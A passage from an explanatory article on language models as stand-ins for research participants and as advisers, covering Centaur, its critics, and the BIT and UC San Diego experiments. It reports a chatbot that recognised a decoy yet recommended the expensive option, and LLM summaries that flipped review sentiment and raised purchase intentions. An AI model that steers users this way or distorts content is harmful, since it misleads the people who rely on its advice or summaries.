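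Centaur reads the instructions, the participant's earlier choices and their outcomes, and predicts the next choice. Binz and colleagues tested it on people whose data they had left out of training. It assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices people actually made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. These averages are geometric means calculated from the published scores. Centaur also beat Llama on experiments outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

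Much of the published criticism concerns the participant's earlier choices, which the prompt includes. A person who has pressed the same button nine times will probably press it again, and a model can learn this without understanding the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur still beat the specialised models when the prompt contained no task, but did worse than those models on some tasks when the prompt contained no history of choices.

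In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the task instructions with an order to always choose J. A model that followed the order would no longer choose as the participants did. Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. Its predictions were better still with the original instructions, so it was using some of what they contained.

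Predicting the next choice is also easier than simulating a whole experiment, in which the model has to build on its own earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur this way on a task with two options. One gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 rounds. People switch to the better option within several rounds. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs never did. The original Llama adapted more successfully, although it was worse at predicting individual choices.

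Another of their tests, the horizon task, is a real counterpart to the hospital example. Players choose between two options with uncertain rewards, and people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, close to people's 52.78. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this increase in exploration, which the task was designed to measure. Their finding partly conflicts with that of Binz and colleagues, who had also reported a human-like amount of exploration.

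Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it, and *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares Centaur to a reader guessing how a story about a participant will end. These objections matter less for a stand-in, which only has to behave like a person, than for a theory of the mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers also reports that Centaur behaves in ways no person could. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven.

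Centaur's developers do not seem to have published a point-by-point reply. The closest is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several of those developers and one of the critics who had tested Centaur on the horizon task. The team had AI agents develop theories of how people choose between two products. The agents designed experiments to distinguish two competing theories, collected simulated answers from Centaur, and rewrote the theory that fitted worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two final theories on ten experiments with people.

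| Theory | Typical error in predicting people's choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Better theory found with Centaur | 14 |
| Other theory found with Centaur | 18 |
| Decide on the most reliable feature that differs | 33 |
| Count which product wins on more features | 40 |
| Theories found with people | 13 |

The errors are square roots of the published averages. The last two rows before the human comparison are the simple rules that the agents started from, so beating them is a fairly weak test. But the theories found with Centaur did almost as well as those found with people, even though the theories found with people were developed on these same ten experiments.

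Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can be inaccurate and still useful, because it only has to get the differences between competing theories right. This defence works better for exaggerated biases than for reversed ones. If one theory predicts that a change will raise people's answers and the other predicts it will lower them, a simulator that doubles the effect still favours the right theory, but one that reverses it favours the wrong one. The researchers recommend switching to human participants when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments differ too much from Centaur's training data.

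A small human sample can also correct a simulation. *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2024) recommends collecting at least some real responses, so that simulated participants add to the human data instead of replacing it. For example, a model might predict an average effect of +12 points for 50 advertisements. On ten chosen at random, it predicts an average of +14, but the average effect in people is +5. The model is 9 points too high on those ten, and subtracting that error from the overall estimate gives +3. The same method can correct a reversed effect if the human sample is large enough to measure the error reliably.

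### Can an adviser's bias cancel the user's?

For advice, a reversed bias might seem useful, since the adviser's error could cancel the user's. A simple formula shows when this would work. If a user gives the model's advice a weight w between 0 and 1, then:

final bias = (1 − w) × user's bias + w × model's bias

The table shows the final bias of a user who starts at +20 points.

| Weight given to advice | Reversed model (−20) | Unbiased model (0) | Exaggerating model (+40) |
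|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +12 | +16 | +24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +10 | +30 |
| 0.8 | −12 | +4 | +36 |

The reversed model cancels the bias completely only when the user gives the advice exactly half the weight. A user who gives it more weight ends up biased in the opposite direction. The unbiased model reduces the bias at every weight and never reverses it, so it is the safer adviser even though it sometimes helps less.

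These figures are predictions from assumed scores, and real users may not combine advice with their own views in this way. The chatbots' strong omission bias could make users more reluctant to act, but Cheung and colleagues did not measure what people decided after reading the advice.

### What a chatbot did to five decisions

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural research to policy, measured how chatbots affect users' decisions in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). BIT had 3,793 adults in the UK and US make a series of decisions, either alone or with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One chatbot group could consult it if they wished. A second had to send it at least one message before answering. A third also had to send a message, but their version asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

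In the sunk cost test, participants had paid a nonrefundable $300 or $30 to book a hotel room for a meeting, then heard that a better room was available free. In the test of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out, a taxi driver had taken the more reliable of two routes, and the passenger had either caught or missed a flight. Participants then chose a route for the next trip. In the anchoring test, participants estimated daily births in the United States after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000.

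In the decoy test, participants saw offers for a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive one that included the print edition. Half also saw a decoy, the print edition alone at the higher price. In the trolley problem, participants judged whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man in front of it.

The table gives the size of each effect, calculated from BIT's regression results. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without a chatbot.

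| Effect | No chatbot | Optional | Required | Required, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (points) | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias (points) | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring (births per day) | 23,600 | 9,600* | 800* | 19,600 |
| Decoy: fall in cheap option (points) | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |
| Trolley: switching minus pushing (points) | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56* |

Among people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the sunk cost effect fell by almost half and outcome bias by about two-thirds. On sunk costs, the chatbot recommended the better room regardless of how much the user had already paid. An unbiased adviser would do the same, so the improvement is not evidence that a reversed bias can cancel a human one.

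Anchoring almost disappeared, although BIT's text puts the remaining effect at 2,000 births, while its regression implies 800. But the chatbot could tell users roughly how many babies are born each day. The median estimates in this group were about 8,800 after the low anchor and 9,700 after the high one, both close to the true figure of 9,900. The experiment shows that supplying a fact can overcome an anchor, but it is weak evidence about questions the chatbot can't answer correctly.

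On the decoy test, the chatbot increased the bias. Without the chatbot, the decoy drew some people away from the cheap subscription but did not increase sales of the expensive one. When BIT tried the chatbot, it sometimes warned that the high price was a trick and recommended the cheap subscription. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could correctly identify it and still recommend the expensive subscription because it compared well with the decoy, so being able to name the bias evidently did not stop the chatbot from passing it on. By the formula above, the effect could rise from 10 to 30 points only if the chatbot's own recommendations shifted by at least 30 points.

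In the trolley cases, people who used the reflective chatbot judged pushing the man and switching the train more alike, mainly because approval of pushing him rose from about 14% to 27%. This greater consistency is harder to call an improvement, because many moral theories treat pushing him as worse than switching the train.

None of this carried over to later decisions. BIT removed the chatbot and gave everyone a new decoy problem about gym membership and a new sunk cost problem about a cinema ticket. The groups did not differ significantly in either bias. People seem to have taken the chatbot's answers without learning a way of thinking they could use on their own, although one short session gave them little chance to learn.

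The experiment's main weakness is that many people dropped out. In the group without a chatbot, 94% of attentive participants finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective one. BIT calculates that, under the worst assumptions about the missing people, some of the results could shrink substantially or reverse. But dropout alone is not a very convincing explanation for the smaller biases, because the reflective group lost even more people and showed no significant reduction in sunk cost, outcome bias or anchoring.

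### Summaries that change the message

A chatbot can also affect a decision without giving advice. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the original reviews.

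This gap of 32 percentage points was measured in people but does not apply to summaries in general, because the researchers deliberately chose summaries that had greatly changed the review's tone, for instance from negative to positive. Across all the summaries they examined, the models changed the sentiment in 26.5% of cases. If each of those changes raised purchases by 32 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be about 8 points. The true average could well be lower, since not every change is so extreme or makes the review more positive. The models were also small or old, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo came from a major commercial service.

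The summaries replaced the original wording rather than simply adding to a bias readers already had, so readers had no way to notice that a complaint had been left out. The formula for advice assumes that users have formed their own view, but these readers had not.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a model's reversed bias can cancel a human one. Researchers could give people decisions where they tend to favour the status quo, and have one group consult a model with a reliable bias towards change. A second group would consult a model whose advice doesn't depend on which option is the status quo. Recording people's choices before and after the advice would show how much weight they gave it, and whether the reversed model reduced their bias or pushed them into the opposite one.
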